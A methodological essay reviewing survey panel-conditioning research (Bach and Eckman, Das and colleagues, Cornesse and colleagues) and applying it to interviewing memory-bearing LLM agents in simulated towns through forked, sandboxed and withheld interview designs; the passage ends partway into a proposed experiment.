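Comparing people who have answered several times with people who are new to the survey can give a misleading estimate of what repeated interviewing does. The experienced group contains only those who were willing to keep taking part, and they may have been different from the start. In Bach and Eckman's study, 64% of those who would go on to take part in the survey had attended a government employment programme before the first interview, compared with 62% of those who wouldn't, so the interviews can't have caused this difference.

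One remedy is a refreshment sample, a group of new people drawn from the same population at a later wave. In *Can I Use a Panel?*, Das, Toepoel and van Soest (2007) used one to check a Dutch internet panel. In 2003, 19.3% of the panel said they knew what campylobacter was (a bacterium that causes food poisoning). Two years later, 28.1% of the remaining members said so, compared with 21.9% of the refreshment sample. The gap of about 6 points could come from conditioning, dropout or both.

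Das and colleagues then calculated how much of the gap dropout could explain. Of the original sample, 18.8% had dropped out. If everyone who would have known the word without the first interview had stayed, they would make up 21.9 / 81.2 = 27.0% of the remaining members, and conditioning would account for only 1.1 points. If as many of them as possible had dropped out, conditioning would account for 24.3 points. Under the researchers' more moderate assumptions, it accounted for about 6 points, or nearly the whole gap.

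The range of possible effects is narrower when fewer people leave the panel. For a question about a Dutch pension information service, dropout was 10.7% and the lowest possible effect was 3.9 points, which was statistically significant. The researchers could therefore show conditioning without assuming anything about who had left.

Surveys with rotating groups have a built-in comparison sample. Since 2006, the General Social Survey has interviewed each new group up to three times, two years apart. In 2008, one group was answering for the second time and another for the first, and both had lived through the same events. To deal with dropout, a researcher can limit the comparison to 2006 starters who came back in 2008 and 2008 starters who came back in 2010, which requires three waves of interviews. Halpern-Manners compared groups of this kind and concluded that conditioning could affect a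 wide range of attitudes and behaviour, including many that sociologists commonly study.

With either method, who ends up in each group depends partly on who decides to stay. Random assignment forms the groups by chance alone, and researchers have randomised both whether people are invited to a survey and how often they have to answer.

### Interviews that changed what people did

Bach and Eckman used random invitations to a yearly survey to study people on long-term unemployment benefit in Germany. Their sample contained 38,350 people in households selected for the survey and the same number who were eligible but not selected. In each of the first three waves, interviewers asked about participation in government programmes such as job application training. The outcomes came from administrative records, so changes in what people chose to tell interviewers couldn't affect the results.

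Only about 23% of the selected people lived in households that took part. Comparing them with everyone else would have brought back the problem of self-selection, so Bach and Eckman compared all the selected people, including those who refused, with people who weren't selected. After the first wave, take-up was about 1 percentage point higher among those selected. If the invitation alone had no effect, the whole difference must come from the 23% in participating households, whose take-up would have risen by a little over 4 points. The full calculation, which also adjusts for age, education and work history, gave 4.8 points.

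| | Take-up among participants | Estimated effect of the survey | Implied take-up without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After wave 1 | 27% | +4.8 points | 22% |
| After wave 2 | 39% | +6.4 points | 33% |
| After wave 3 | 46% | +7.5 points | 39% |

The last column is a rough subtraction, because the participation rates don't include the same adjustments as the estimates. It is still a reason for caution about the growth of the effect, which Bach and Eckman attribute to the additional waves. Take-up was rising anyway, and each time the effect was about a fifth of what take-up would have been without the survey. The number of interviews was also not randomised.

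The evidence that the survey had some effect is stronger. The same method found no difference in attendance at programmes before the survey began, as expected if the groups were comparable. Bach and Eckman also think their estimates are probably too low, because privacy rules kept them from identifying individual respondents. They had to count every member of a participating household, including some who had not been interviewed.

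The survey had no detectable effect on how quickly people found work, which the programmes were meant to help them do. Participants took an estimated 17 days longer to find a job, with a standard error of 27 days. An interview can therefore change the behaviour it asks about without detectably changing the outcome that behaviour is meant to produce.

Zwane, Zinman and colleagues (2011), in *Being surveyed can change later behavior and related parameter estimates*, combined five field experiments on households in poorer countries. They chose at random whom to survey about health or household finances, then measured use of a related product without relying on what people said. Being surveyed increased use of water treatment products and take-up of medical insurance in the three health experiments. It had no detectable effect on borrowing in the two experiments on small loans.

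The economist Jed Friedman gives more detail in the World Bank's *Sometimes a survey interview bequeaths more than the token gift of appreciation*. In one of two experiments in the Philippines, surveyed households were 25% more likely to take up health insurance (a relative increase, as from 20% to 25%), even when the offer came several months after the interview. The households had answered hundreds of questions. At most six were about insurance, so they would have found it hard to guess what the study was about. None asked what they intended to do, so they had made no promise to keep.

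Zwane and colleagues suggest that the survey worked as a reminder. People can attend to only so many things, and a few questions may have brought to mind something they had neglected. Friedman adds that borrowing may already be on people's minds, which would explain why the surveys didn't affect it. That explanation is plausible, but it came after the results.

Conditioning can also distort estimates of other effects. In one of the health experiments, frequently surveying families about diarrhoea biased estimates of how much a cleaner water source improved their health. One possible reason is that families asked about diarrhoea every few weeks start treating their water, which leaves less for the cleaner source to improve. The dry town has the same structure, with a drought in place of the water source.

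An interview can change people's behavior in a direction researchers wouldn't guess. Bach and Eckman describe a study by Crossley and colleagues, who used administrative records to follow members of a Dutch online panel after an interview about saving for retirement and found that the interview made them save less on average. Several older studies found that people who answer questions before an election are more likely to vote, but a later experiment found no such effect.

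### Small effects and missing ones

Many comparisons find little or no effect from repeated interviewing. *Can I Use a Panel?* reports effects of 5 to 7 points on three questions about what people knew, but no significant effect on questions about behaviour, attitudes or expectations. A first interview also made no clear difference on one knowledge question, whether people had heard of salmonella, which almost everybody already had (96.8%).

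*Relating Question Type to Panel Conditioning* describes a similar pattern in nine questions answered by 981 experienced respondents and 2,809 new ones. Conditioning appeared only in knowledge questions about little-known subjects. People who answer "I don't know" may look up the answer afterwards, which fits the cognitive stimulus account.

The lack of a significant effect on attitudes does not show that there was no effect. For a question about Turkey joining the European Union, Das and colleagues estimated an effect of 1.8 points with a standard error of 2.2. The true effect could be anywhere from about −2.6 to +6.2 points, so it may have been as large as some of the effects on knowledge.

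Cornesse, Blom and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on Panel Conditioning Effects when Increasing the Surveying Frequency*, randomised how often members of a German internet panel were surveyed. In March 2020, they invited 5,598 members to answer a ten-minute questionnaire about COVID-19 and its effects every week for 16 weeks. Another 799 members continued with only the usual survey every two months. The researchers compared both groups' answers to that regular survey over the following year and a half.

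The researchers ran 112 comparisons and found significant differences in 21. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce five or six. They therefore applied a stricter threshold that accounts for the number of tests, and adjusted for differences in characteristics such as age and education. Five differences remained, four of them on questions about the pandemic. The weekly respondents felt less threatened by COVID-19 (by 0.81 points on an 11-point scale) but were more concerned about it in general (by 0.22 points on a 4-point scale).

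The strict threshold makes false alarms unlikely, but it also hides small effects. Before the correction, 36% of the questions that mentioned COVID-19 showed a difference, as did 21% of the other questions taken from the weekly study and 11% of the unrelated ones. This suggests that frequent questioning affected answers mainly on the subject people had been asked about.

Every member of the control group in this experiment had already received at least ten invitations to the regular survey, and some had received 46. Cornesse and colleagues therefore measured how extra interviews affect people who are used to being interviewed. If the largest change comes between the first and second interviews, both groups had gone through it long before the experiment. Randomisation also didn't eliminate dropout entirely, because people given the extra surveys were less likely to answer the regular one in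 three of the ten waves after the weekly study began.

Pennay and colleagues looked for conditioning in Life in Australia, an online panel, by following 1,333 members who answered the same survey on social cohesion every July from 2018 to 2021. The results gave little support to the cognitive stimulus account. Of 28 items, 15 became more consistent from year to year and 13 became less so. Only five of these changes were statistically significant, and three of those were towards less consistency.

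Socially desirable answers became slightly more common. On 13 items about immigration, inequality and discrimination, the average score rose from 3.28 to 3.39 on a scale from 1 to 4.76. Over the three years, 42.5% of panel members moved on balance towards socially desirable answers, 22.5% moved away from them, and 35.0% did neither. Pennay and colleagues suggest that members may come to feel they belong to the panel and want its approval.

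The study had no fresh sample to compare the panel members with, so it couldn't rule out that Australians really had changed their views. This is a serious possibility because most of the rise came in the last wave, during the pandemic, whereas conditioning should appear early.

In 2022, the Pew Research Center evaluated its American Trends Panel, which has more than 10,000 members. Pennay and colleagues report that Amaya and colleagues, who ran the evaluation, found no sign of bias in estimates of news consumption, political discussion, party preference or voting, but that joining the panel slightly increased the share who said they were registered to vote.

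Questions about sensitive behaviour have produced contradictory results. Halpern-Manners describes an experiment in which members of an internet panel answered slightly different questions, assigned at random, in a first interview, then all answered the full set a month or a year later. According to Cornesse and colleagues' review, people who had already answered questions about drunk driving and minor theft were more likely to admit to them in the second interview if it came a month later, but not if it came a year later. Torche and colleagues instead found that earlier questions about alcohol and drugs reduced later admissions, even after a year. Trust may have been the stronger influence in the first study and embarrassment in the second, but no one could have predicted this from the mechanisms alone.

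Together, the studies suggest that interviews can change what people do, mostly in ways related to the questions. The best-designed experiments show this clearly for a few kinds of behaviour. The evidence that interviews change attitudes is weaker, partly because researchers can't confirm an attitude from anything outside the interview.

### What could carry over to agents

An agent differs from a panel member in ways that affect nearly every proposed mechanism.

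| | People in a panel | Memory-bearing agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier answers | People forget them or remember them roughly | Retrieval may return them word for word, in paraphrase or not at all |
| Time between interviews | People think, talk and look things up | Agents do only what the software prompts them to do |
| Long questionnaires | People tire and look for short cuts | Agents don't tire |
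| Leaving the study | People refuse, move away or lose interest | Agents leave only if they die or the run ends |
| Other participants | Most never meet | Many live in the same town |
| The same individual without an interview | Nobody can observe this | A researcher can run an uninterviewed copy |

The reminder effect carries over to agents most easily, because a prompt has limited space, just as a person has limited attention. The effect doesn't depend on the agent having promised anything, and the households in the Philippines hadn't promised anything either. The reminder probably fades in people as other concerns take over, but it can return at full strength in an agent whenever the old interview record matches the situation.

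The explanation that people remember a ready-made answer also has a close counterpart in agents. On day 1 the agent has to work out whether it would share its water, and on day 10 it may find the conclusion in its prompt. But repeating the answer adds to the agent's memory without strengthening anything inside the language model, so there is no particular reason to expect most of the change to occur between the first two interviews. A fifth interview may add as much as the second did, or it may trigger a reflection that the first four didn't.

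People can keep thinking about a question after an interview ends, but this applies only partly to agents. An agent does nothing with the question until its software builds another prompt. Software with reflection, planning and conversation does this often, as with the agent that filled extra jars after its interview. An agent whose software only retrieves memories and acts on them has no equivalent of later thought.

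Agents are also less able to look things up. The most consistent finding about attitudes and knowledge in panels is that people learn about obscure subjects after being asked about them. An agent in a simulated town can't read about campylobacter unless the town contains a source of information, and the underlying model's training data probably covered it already. This effect may therefore be one of the least likely to appear in agents.

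Interviews could affect simulated agents more than people in survey panels, because interviewed agents often talk to each other. About 4 million households in Germany were receiving benefits when researchers selected some 29,000 for the survey that Bach and Eckman studied, so few participants would have known each other. The calculation depends on this, because it assumes that one person's interview doesn't affect another person's behaviour. In a simulated town, a researcher often interviews everyone, and then the residents talk to each other. Two neighbours who have both told the researcher that they would share their water may encourage each other to do it. Studies of people who mostly don't know each other can't show how much these conversations would increase the effects of interviewing.

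An agent has no reason to take short cuts, such as claiming to be out of work to avoid further questions, though a model trained on human writing might imitate a bored respondent. It may still repeat its earlier answers if it retrieves them. Members of the Life in Australia panel gave the same answer in all four years to an average of 10.7 of the 28 questions, and Pennay and colleagues couldn't tell whether this reflected firm opinions or habit. With an agent, researchers could at least check the saved prompts to see whether the earlier answer was there to copy.

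Research on people doesn't settle whether a stored answer acts as a commitment. Bach and Eckman couldn't tell whether their participants joined programmes because the questions had made them think or because they were embarrassed to say they hadn't joined any. The insurance experiments show that behaviour can change even when people haven't stated an intention. An agent has no reputation with the interviewer to protect, so evidence on commitment in agents has to come from studies of models.

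Agents rarely drop out, so the main difficulty in the human studies doesn't arise unless the simulation lets agents die. If an interview makes agents in a desert more generous with their water, the generous ones may be less likely to live to day 10, and a comparison of the survivors will mix the interview's effect on generosity with its effect on survival.

Researchers can't assume that an effect measured in human panels will be the same size in agents. Even among people, the effect of being surveyed differs between insurance and loans, and Bach and Eckman warn against applying their result to other behaviour. With agents, the effect also depends on settings that have no human equivalent. The designer sets how quickly an agent's memories lose recency, and a single option may decide whether the interview enters memory at all. The finding that conditioning was stronger after a month than after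 a year reflects how human memory and human lives work, whereas an agent can still retrieve an old answer after a simulated year under some settings.

People also react to the same question in different ways, and their reactions partly cancel out in an average. Agents that run on one language model may react much more alike, so an interview that would influence a few people in a hundred could influence most of the agents or none of them. The 7.5 points in the German survey are therefore not an estimate of the bias in the dry town. Pew's finding that its panel members' party preferences held steady is also no reason to think that agents' values would stay stable.

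## Interviewing without leaving a memory: forked, sandboxed and withheld interviews

Survey researchers can't undo the asking of a question, so they estimate its effect by comparing groups of people. With an agent, the researcher can ask the question and then keep the conversation out of the simulation. In a forked interview, the researcher questions a copy of the agent and then discards the copy. In a sandboxed interview, the researcher questions the running agent in a session that saves nothing to its state. In a withheld interview, the conversation enters the agent's memory as usual, but the researcher deletes it or hides it from retrieval before the agent acts again.

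Each design can fail, because a conversation leaves traces in more places than the list of memories.

### Forked interviews

Suppose that on day 7 in the dry town, the researcher wants to know whether the agent would still share its water with a stranger. A forked interview takes five steps:

1. Pause the town between two time steps, so that no agent is halfway through an action.
2. Save the complete state of the agent and the town.
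3. Load the saved state as a copy with its own storage.
4. Question the copy and write its answers to the researcher's log.
5. Delete the copy and let the original town continue.

An agent's state includes much more than its memories. A copy's answers may be wrong if it lacks part of that state, and the interview may affect the original if the two share any of it.

| Part of the state | If the copy lacks it | If the copy shares it with the original |
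| --- | --- | --- |
| Memories and reflections | It answers as a character with a different past | The interview enters the original's memory |
| Access times | It retrieves different memories | Memories used in the interview count as recent for the original |
| Plans | It can't say what it will do tomorrow | Any change it makes to the plan also changes the original's |
| Pending messages | It misses news that the original is about to receive | It takes a message from the queue, and the original never gets it |
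| Random seed | The researcher can't reproduce its answers | The original's later random draws change |
| World state | It doesn't know that the well is dry | Anything it does happens in the original's town |

The least obvious item is the random seed, the starting number that determines the sequence of random numbers the software generates. If the copy uses the next ten numbers in a shared sequence, the original continues from the eleventh and may meet a different neighbour on day 8. The researcher can then no longer compare that run step by step with an uninterviewed one. Averages over many runs remain unbiased, because one set of random numbers is as good as another.

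Some recent systems save most of the items on this list. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) tests agents by branching their conversations with simulated users. Each snapshot holds the dialogue, the agent's memory and intermediate reasoning, the database behind its tools, and a record of who is due to speak to whom. *WhatIf* (2026), a simulator for exploring policies, saves each agent's position and decisions, the group's messages, prompt histories, and exposure counters after every round. A fork creates a new simulation with its own copy of the history up to the chosen round. For a town that ranks memories as Smallville does, a snapshot would also need to include the memories' access times and the running total of importance that triggers reflection.

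### How the copy's interview can reach the original

An interview with a forked agent is most likely to leak to the original through a database that both use. LangChain's *Persistence* describes two kinds of memory in LangGraph, the company's framework for building agents. Checkpoints save the state of one thread, such as a single conversation, while a store holds information that every thread can read. According to LangChain's *use time travel*, forking from a checkpoint creates a new branch and leaves the original history intact. But forking does not isolate the store, which both agents can still read.

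Suppose the designer of the dry town keeps each agent's recent conversation in a thread and its long-term memories in a store. The researcher forks the thread on day 7 and asks the copy about water. The copy's software then saves "Told Person A it would share its water" in the shared store. On day 10, the original searches the store for memories about strangers and water, and finds that sentence. Although the researcher forked the thread as documented, the interview still entered the original's memory. To prevent this, the researcher needs to give the copy its own store, filled with the original's memories as of day 7.

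A shared message queue causes a similar problem. If the copy and the original send messages from the same address, and the copy tells a neighbour about its promise, the neighbour will remember the promise as the original's. The neighbour may then thank the original, which has no memory of the promise. The simplest fix is to disconnect the copy from the queue, since it only has to answer questions.

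The problem isn't specific to LangGraph. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that rewinding a conversation does not undo a database update. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts 12 systems by what their checkpoints restore. The frameworks LangGraph and CrewAI save the state they manage themselves, such as messages and task progress. Several coding tools save project files. E2B, a service that runs agents on isolated cloud machines, saves a machine's files and working memory, including running programs, and can start several copies from one snapshot.

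Copying the whole machine is safer than copying a list of items, because it includes things the researcher forgot to list. It still doesn't copy a memory database on another server. Guo and colleagues' system, Planarian, handles supported outside services by recording how to undo each change.

When an agent returns to an earlier state, Planarian supplies a description of what happened on previous attempts, to be added to the agent's context. This helps a coding agent avoid repeating a mistake, but in a forked interview it could expose the original agent to what its copy had said, so the researcher would have to disable the feature.

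### Asking after the run has finished

The researcher can save the state on day 7, let the run finish, and only then load and question the copy. By that point the original has made all its decisions, so no leak can change them. The researcher can also ask questions prompted by what happened on day 10. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* used saved states in this way to repeat its personality questionnaire. LangGraph makes this fairly easy because, with saving switched on, it creates a checkpoint after every step. Wu and colleagues report that it sets no default limit on how many it keeps.

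The copy from day 7 can still give wrong answers if it reads a memory store that now contains memories from days 8 to 10. For example, it may say that it has already turned a stranger away. The researcher therefore has to save the contents of the store on day 7 too.

A researcher can rebuild the full state from a log instead of saving it. *SocioVerse2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this to compare alternative histories of a simulated society. It restarts from the same initial conditions and applies the recorded actions up to the chosen step, without calling the language model. An agent's memory in this system is a list of its own recent actions, eight steps long by default, so the log contains everything needed to rebuild it. In one example, a branch keeps the first four steps of an eight-step run, and the model makes new decisions only for the last four.

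The same method would need a fuller log for a Smallville agent. The language model writes that agent's reflections and importance ratings and might write different ones when the state is rebuilt, so the log has to contain the originals. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) gives a way to check the rebuilt state. The software calculates a hash, a short code that almost certainly changes if the data change, for both the original state and the rebuilt one. If the hashes match, the researcher has the right agent.

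Even a perfect copy gives only one of the answers the agent might have given. LangChain warns that model calls made after a LangGraph checkpoint may return different results each time. *RippleCP* (2026), a study of when coding agents should save checkpoints, reports the same problem with matched branches, where the better branch in one pair can be the worse one in the next. An interviewer can therefore put the same question to several copies and report how much their answers vary.

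### Sandboxed interviews

A sandboxed interview on day 7 needs no copy:

1. Pause the agent and the town's clock.
2. Open a session that can read the agent's state but can't change it.
3. Retrieve memories and put the question to the model in the usual way.
4. Write the answer to the researcher's log.
5. Close the session and check that the agent's state hasn't changed.

AgentSociety 2's `ask` command is meant to be read-only. That restriction has to cover everything the software might write while preparing and giving an answer, and much of this writing happens before the agent responds.

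The first danger is retrieval, which refreshes access times in software like LangChain's. In a sandboxed interview, the software has to read these times to rank the memories without updating them. If it also counts the question as an event, it has to avoid adding the question's importance rating to the total that triggers reflection. Memory cleanup, such as deleting near-duplicates, has to stay off until the session ends.

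Cached summaries, which the software stores and reuses, are easier to miss. If the software kept the kind of summary that agents in *Lyfe Agents* write before an interview, an agent questioned about water would return to the dry town focused on strangers and thirst, even though a search of its memory would find no record of the interview.

An interview could also make an agent miss a turn if the clock keeps running while it answers. An agent in MICROVERSE has a fixed time to submit each action, and if it misses the deadline, the software makes it wait for that tick. In a desert where every tick uses up water, a few missed turns could make the agent thirstier and less willing to share.

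A session that saves nothing would also make follow-up questions impossible, because the agent couldn't remember what it had just said. One solution is for the software to read the agent's real state, write any changes to a temporary layer, and delete that layer when the interview ends. Programmers call this copy-on-write, and Guo and colleagues use it to save files without duplicating unchanged ones.

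A sandboxed interview with a temporary layer resembles a forked one, but mistakes have different consequences. In a sandboxed interview, the agent always answers from its complete state, but a single overlooked write changes the agent under study. In a forked interview, forgetting to copy part of the agent usually spoils only the copy's answer, unless the copy and the original share that part. In a study of drift, a few bad answers do less harm than a changed agent, because the researcher can ask again.

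### Withheld interviews

Some software can neither copy an agent nor question it without saving the conversation. The researcher can then remove the interview afterwards:

1. Pause the town and save a list of the agent's memories, access times, summaries and plans.
2. Interview the agent and let the software store what it normally stores.
3. Copy the answers to the researcher's log.
4. Delete or hide every new record, and restore everything on the list that has changed.
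5. Let the agent continue.

Deleting a record keeps every part of the software from using it again, but the researcher has to find it first, and a search for the wording of the question will miss a paraphrase. Deleting everything the software created between the start and end of the interview is safer, but this works only if the town was paused. Otherwise, the agent could also lose its memory of something that happened in the town during the interview, such as a quarrel.

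Hiding an interview keeps the record but marks it as off limits. The researcher can reverse a mistake, but every part of the software that reads memory has to check for the mark. Otherwise, retrieval may skip the interview while reflection still includes it. Hidden records can also displace other memories. If the software keeps only the latest 200 entries and counts hidden ones, five hidden answers will push out five older memories.

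A hidden record can affect the agent even when nothing reads its text. Smallville's formula rescales importance to the range found in the agent's memory. In the earlier example, that range was 1 to 9, so a quarrel rated 7 scored (7 − 1) / (9 − 1) = 0.75. If the software still counts a hidden interview rated 10, the quarrel's score falls to (7 − 1) / (10 − 1) = 0.67, which makes it slightly less likely to be retrieved. To avoid this, the software must exclude hidden records before it calculates anything.

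Tools that undo an agent's work may remove only part of an interview. Wu and colleagues describe an agent called Hermes, whose rollback command restores saved files but removes only the latest turn of the conversation. If each question took one turn, using the command once after a five-question interview would leave the first four questions and answers in the conversation.

### When the removal comes too late

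If the researcher interviews the agent at 9:00 but doesn't delete the record until noon, the interview stays in the agent's memory for three hours. Deleting it doesn't undo any effect it had on the agent's behavior during that time.

| What the agent did before noon | What remains | What the researcher would have to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reflected on the interview | A conclusion that it is generous | Find and remove every reflection that used the interview |
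| Changed its plans | A plan to fill extra jars | Restore the old plan, which may no longer fit the day |
| Told a neighbour about its promise | Memories in both agents | Remove them from both, and from anyone the neighbour told |
| Filled the jars | More water in the house | Change the town by hand |

Reflections are the easiest to trace because Smallville agents cite the records that support each one. The researcher can remove the reflections that cite the interview, then any that cite those. But suppose an agent concludes that it is generous, citing both the interview and three kind acts towards neighbours. It might have reached that conclusion from the kind acts alone. Deleting the reflection may therefore remove something the agent would have had without the interview, but keeping it may preserve an effect of the interview.

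Deletion cannot settle that question. The researcher could instead load the town as it was before 9:00 and run the morning again without the interview, though this morning might differ from the one that would have happened the first time. Rerunning it also requires a complete saved state, and a researcher who has one could have avoided the problem by forking the agent.

### Questions that affect each other

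All three designs can keep an interview from affecting what the agent does later, but an early answer can still affect a later one within the same interview. If the researcher first asks whether generosity matters to the agent and it says yes, that answer will be in the prompt when the researcher next asks about sharing water.

Asking questions together can change a model's answers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a test in which language models rated a business venture on ten criteria, either all in one prompt or in ten separate prompts. Many ratings differed significantly between the two formats, though most differences were small to moderate. The test used only one venture description, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect usually is.

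The effect of question order depends on the model. In *CAPE* (2025), GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo gave stable answers to a personality questionnaire whatever the order. The answers from Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B changed noticeably with the order, especially when questions about the same trait came together. All four models are now old, so researchers need to test for order effects in the model they are using.

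The remedy is to ask each question of a separate copy, each loaded from the same saved state. *QSTN* (2025), a tool for giving questionnaires to language models, has a similar single-item option that puts every question in a new context. Follow-up questions are an exception. "Why?" makes sense only to a copy that remembers the previous question, so the researcher should ask both of the same copy.

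Putting each question to a separate copy of the agent takes more tokens (words or pieces of words) in total, because every prompt has to describe the agent again. In *SCBO* (2026), a study of cheaper ways to run surveys on language models, the repeated part of the prompt averaged 491 tokens for World Values Survey questions, compared with 71 for the question itself. At those lengths, ten questions take about 1,200 tokens in a single prompt and 5,600 in ten separate prompts. The difference is larger for an agent whose prompt also includes pages of memories.

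A researcher who can't run separate copies can ask the questions in the same order on days 1, 4 and 7. The effect of question order then partly cancels out when comparing answers across days, provided the effect is about as strong on day 7 as on day 1.

### An agent that doesn't remember being asked

Most people in a drought have never told a researcher whether they would share their water, so an agent that doesn't remember its interviews usually represents them better than one that does.

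The lack of memory makes some questions harder to ask. On day 7, the researcher may want to ask why the agent's answer has changed since day 1, but the agent has no record of its earlier answer. The researcher can show that answer to a copy of the agent, ask what has changed, and then discard the copy. The copy's reply will depend on having seen the old answer, so it shouldn't count as one of the regular measurements.

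A more practical objection is that an interview removed from an agent's memory can still affect the agent, because its memory may now contradict what other characters remember. Suppose a neighbour sees a woman with a notebook spend an hour at the agent's house. After the researcher removes the interview, the neighbour asks what the woman wanted, and the agent says that nobody came. The neighbour concludes that the agent is hiding something and stops trusting it.

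A sandboxed interview can cause the same trouble if the interviewer appears in the town. The researcher should therefore keep the interviewer out of the simulated world and stop its clock, so that the agents don't see a visitor or have a missing hour to explain. If the interviewer has to appear, forking the whole town solves the problem, because the neighbours' memories of her are discarded with the copy.

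### What copies cost

Forking takes fairly little time and storage, because the copy exists only long enough to answer. In *RippleCP*, saving a coding agent's checkpoint took 4.4 seconds on average and restoring one took 9.7 seconds. The average compressed file was about 14 megabytes. At those rates, interviewing 25 agents on each of three days would add a total of about 18 minutes of saving and restoring, if done one agent at a time, and about a gigabyte of files.

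Simulated residents may need more or less storage than coding agents, and these checkpoints left out running programs. Guo and colleagues, whose checkpoints include them, report that managing the saved states added 1% to 3% to the time agents took to complete administration tasks. Interviewing the copy requires model calls, as any other interview would. Rebuilding a state from a log, as Zhang and colleagues do, requires no new model calls for the steps the copy inherits.

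The larger burden is the researcher's time, because someone has to find every database, queue, cache and counter that the agents share, and check them again after each software update. This work is hardest to justify in a small exploratory study, which could instead save a few complete states and interview copies at the end, when leaks can no longer affect the original.

### When the agent should remember

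Some interviews belong in the agent's memory because they are part of the story. Examples include questions from a journalist who lives in the dry town, a police interview in a simulated crime, and a job interview in a simulated labour market.

A study of public commitment also requires agents to remember what they said. It might test whether people who promise at a town meeting to share their water are more likely to do it. The promise is the cause under study, and it can't have its full effect unless the agent and its neighbours both remember it. Agents built from interviews, as in *TUX*, and agents that stand in for members of a survey panel also have to keep their answers.

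These studies may still need interviews that stay out of the agents' memory. After the town meeting, the researcher might ask each agent in private how strongly it feels bound by its promise. Storing that question would remind the agent of the promise and strengthen the effect the researcher is trying to measure. The researcher should therefore store the public promise in the agent's memory but ask the private question to a copy of the agent.

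The researcher can record the difference in the simulation's design. Zhang and colleagues require each intervention to be declared as an event or a broadcast, and a broadcast has a stated time, content and audience. A town meeting declared this way would appear in the simulation's list of events, so readers could see which conversations the agents were supposed to remember.

### Not asking at all

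A researcher can also study drift by looking at what the agents do. The log of the dry town records who asked for water, who gave it and how much, and reading it after the run can't affect the agents.

The log has no data on how agents that were never visited would treat a stranger, and it doesn't record why other agents refused to share water. An agent may refuse because it no longer cares about strangers or because its own well is empty, and only the first reason is a change in values. An interviewer can tell these apart by asking what the agent would do if it had water to spare.

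Some simulations record reasons along with actions. The agents in *SocioVerse2* give a short first-person reason for every decision. One simulated Chicago household explained a move as "safety offsets low own-group share". *UXAgent* saves its shoppers' reasoning as they go, so a later interview can draw on reasons given at the time. Having to give a reason may influence a decision, but as with the evening diary, this doesn't count as reactivity if the agents would give reasons anyway.

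Saved self-descriptions, such as the profiles in MICROVERSE, come closer to a record of values, but they can record a change only if the agent survives long enough to revise them. Hale, for example, died before its first reflection in six of nine runs, so its profile in those runs could not show any change, even if its time in the desert had changed its values.

Researchers also have to interpret each revision. Ng and colleagues sorted changes in the agents' moral boundaries with a list of keywords and corrected some of the results by hand. They have not tested this method against independent human raters, and they call the counts provisional. A fixed-scale interview question avoids this problem because the agent gives the rating itself.

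Logs and interviews work best together. The log records what the agents did, and copies of the agents can answer questions about situations that never arose. In the dry town, a researcher could check the log to see whether each agent that met a stranger shared, and ask copies of the other agents what they would have done. The results should report the two kinds of evidence separately, because agents don't always do what they say they would.

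### Choosing a design

If the software can save a complete state, interviewing copies after the run is the safest choice, because a mistake can then spoil an answer but can't change what the agents did. A sandboxed interview is reasonable when the simulator has a read-only mode that the researcher has tested. Withholding makes sense mainly when the software supports neither of these, and only if the researcher removes the interview from the agent's memory before anyone in the town acts again.

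| Design | What it protects against | What can leak | Cost | Suitable use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forked, during the run | The original retrieving the interview | Shared stores, queues and random numbers | Saving and loading each copy | Studies that need answers before the run ends |
| Forked, after the run | Any effect on the original's behaviour | Later memories may reach the copy | Storing complete states | Most studies of drift |
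| Sandboxed | Saving the interview to the running agent | Access times, summaries, counters, lost turns | Little computing, careful testing | Simulators with a tested read-only mode |
| Withheld by deleting | Retrieval of the deleted records | Reflections, plans, other agents' memories | Finding and restoring every change | Software that can't copy agents or block writes |
| Withheld by hiding | Retrieval, if all the software respects the mark | Reflection, memory limits, rescaled scores | Changing every routine that reads memory | Studies that may need to restore the record |
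| One copy per question | Earlier answers affecting later ones, as well as what forking prevents | The same as for other forked interviews | Repeating the agent's context for each question | Questionnaires about related values |
| Written | Nothing, since the agent is meant to remember | Everything the agent stores or repeats | None beyond the interview | Story events, public promises, simulated survey panels |
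| Logs and self-descriptions only | All effects of interviewing | Nothing from an interview | Coding the records | Behaviour that occurs often enough to count |

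## Experiments that would measure the effect

Readers need to estimate how much interviews changed agents' behavior only when a study saved the interviews to the agents' memory. The direct way to estimate this is to randomly choose which simulated towns store an interview, then compare what their agents do. No published study appears to have done this, though several come close.

### The nearest experiments

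Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, tested how stored memories change an agent's behaviour. Six language models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections in 3,000 trials with fixed search results. A stored preference for a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources cited. A stored distrust of mainstream media raised citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 points. One short memory can therefore change behaviour a lot. But these memories described the user, whose preferences an assistant has good reason to follow, so a record of the agent's own interview may have less influence.

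In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) exchanged whole memories between agents that chat on three social media platforms. When an agent exchanged memories with a strongly authoritarian character, its results on a set of personality tests moved about 60% of the way towards that character's. When they restarted an agent in a running simulation with another agent's memory and conversation state, it behaved like that other agent from its next turn. An interview adds only a few lines to a memory, so its effect could be far smaller.

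Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment closer to an interview in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*. They asked models how traits such as age affect the amount people send in a trust game, then put the models' own answers into the prompt before the game. This made play more consistent with the stated beliefs for only some models. However, the answers were predictions about kinds of people, so the prompt didn't contain a character's own promise about how it would play.

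In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's own reply to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, but measured only how this shifted its reply to a different question on the same topic. The direction of the shift varied widely across 22 models. In one model, an earlier "yes" favoured a later "yes" in only 12% of question pairs, and in another it did so in all of them. Some reversals make sense, since a person who calls chess a sport may deny that it is mainly a hobby. But telling the first model to answer as an assistant instead of a survey respondent raised its share from 12% to 81% on the same kind of questions. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a stored "yes" makes an agent more generous, and should test several models and prompts.

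### Four copies of the dry town

The basic experiment has seven steps:

1. Set up the dry town and save its complete state at the end of day 0.
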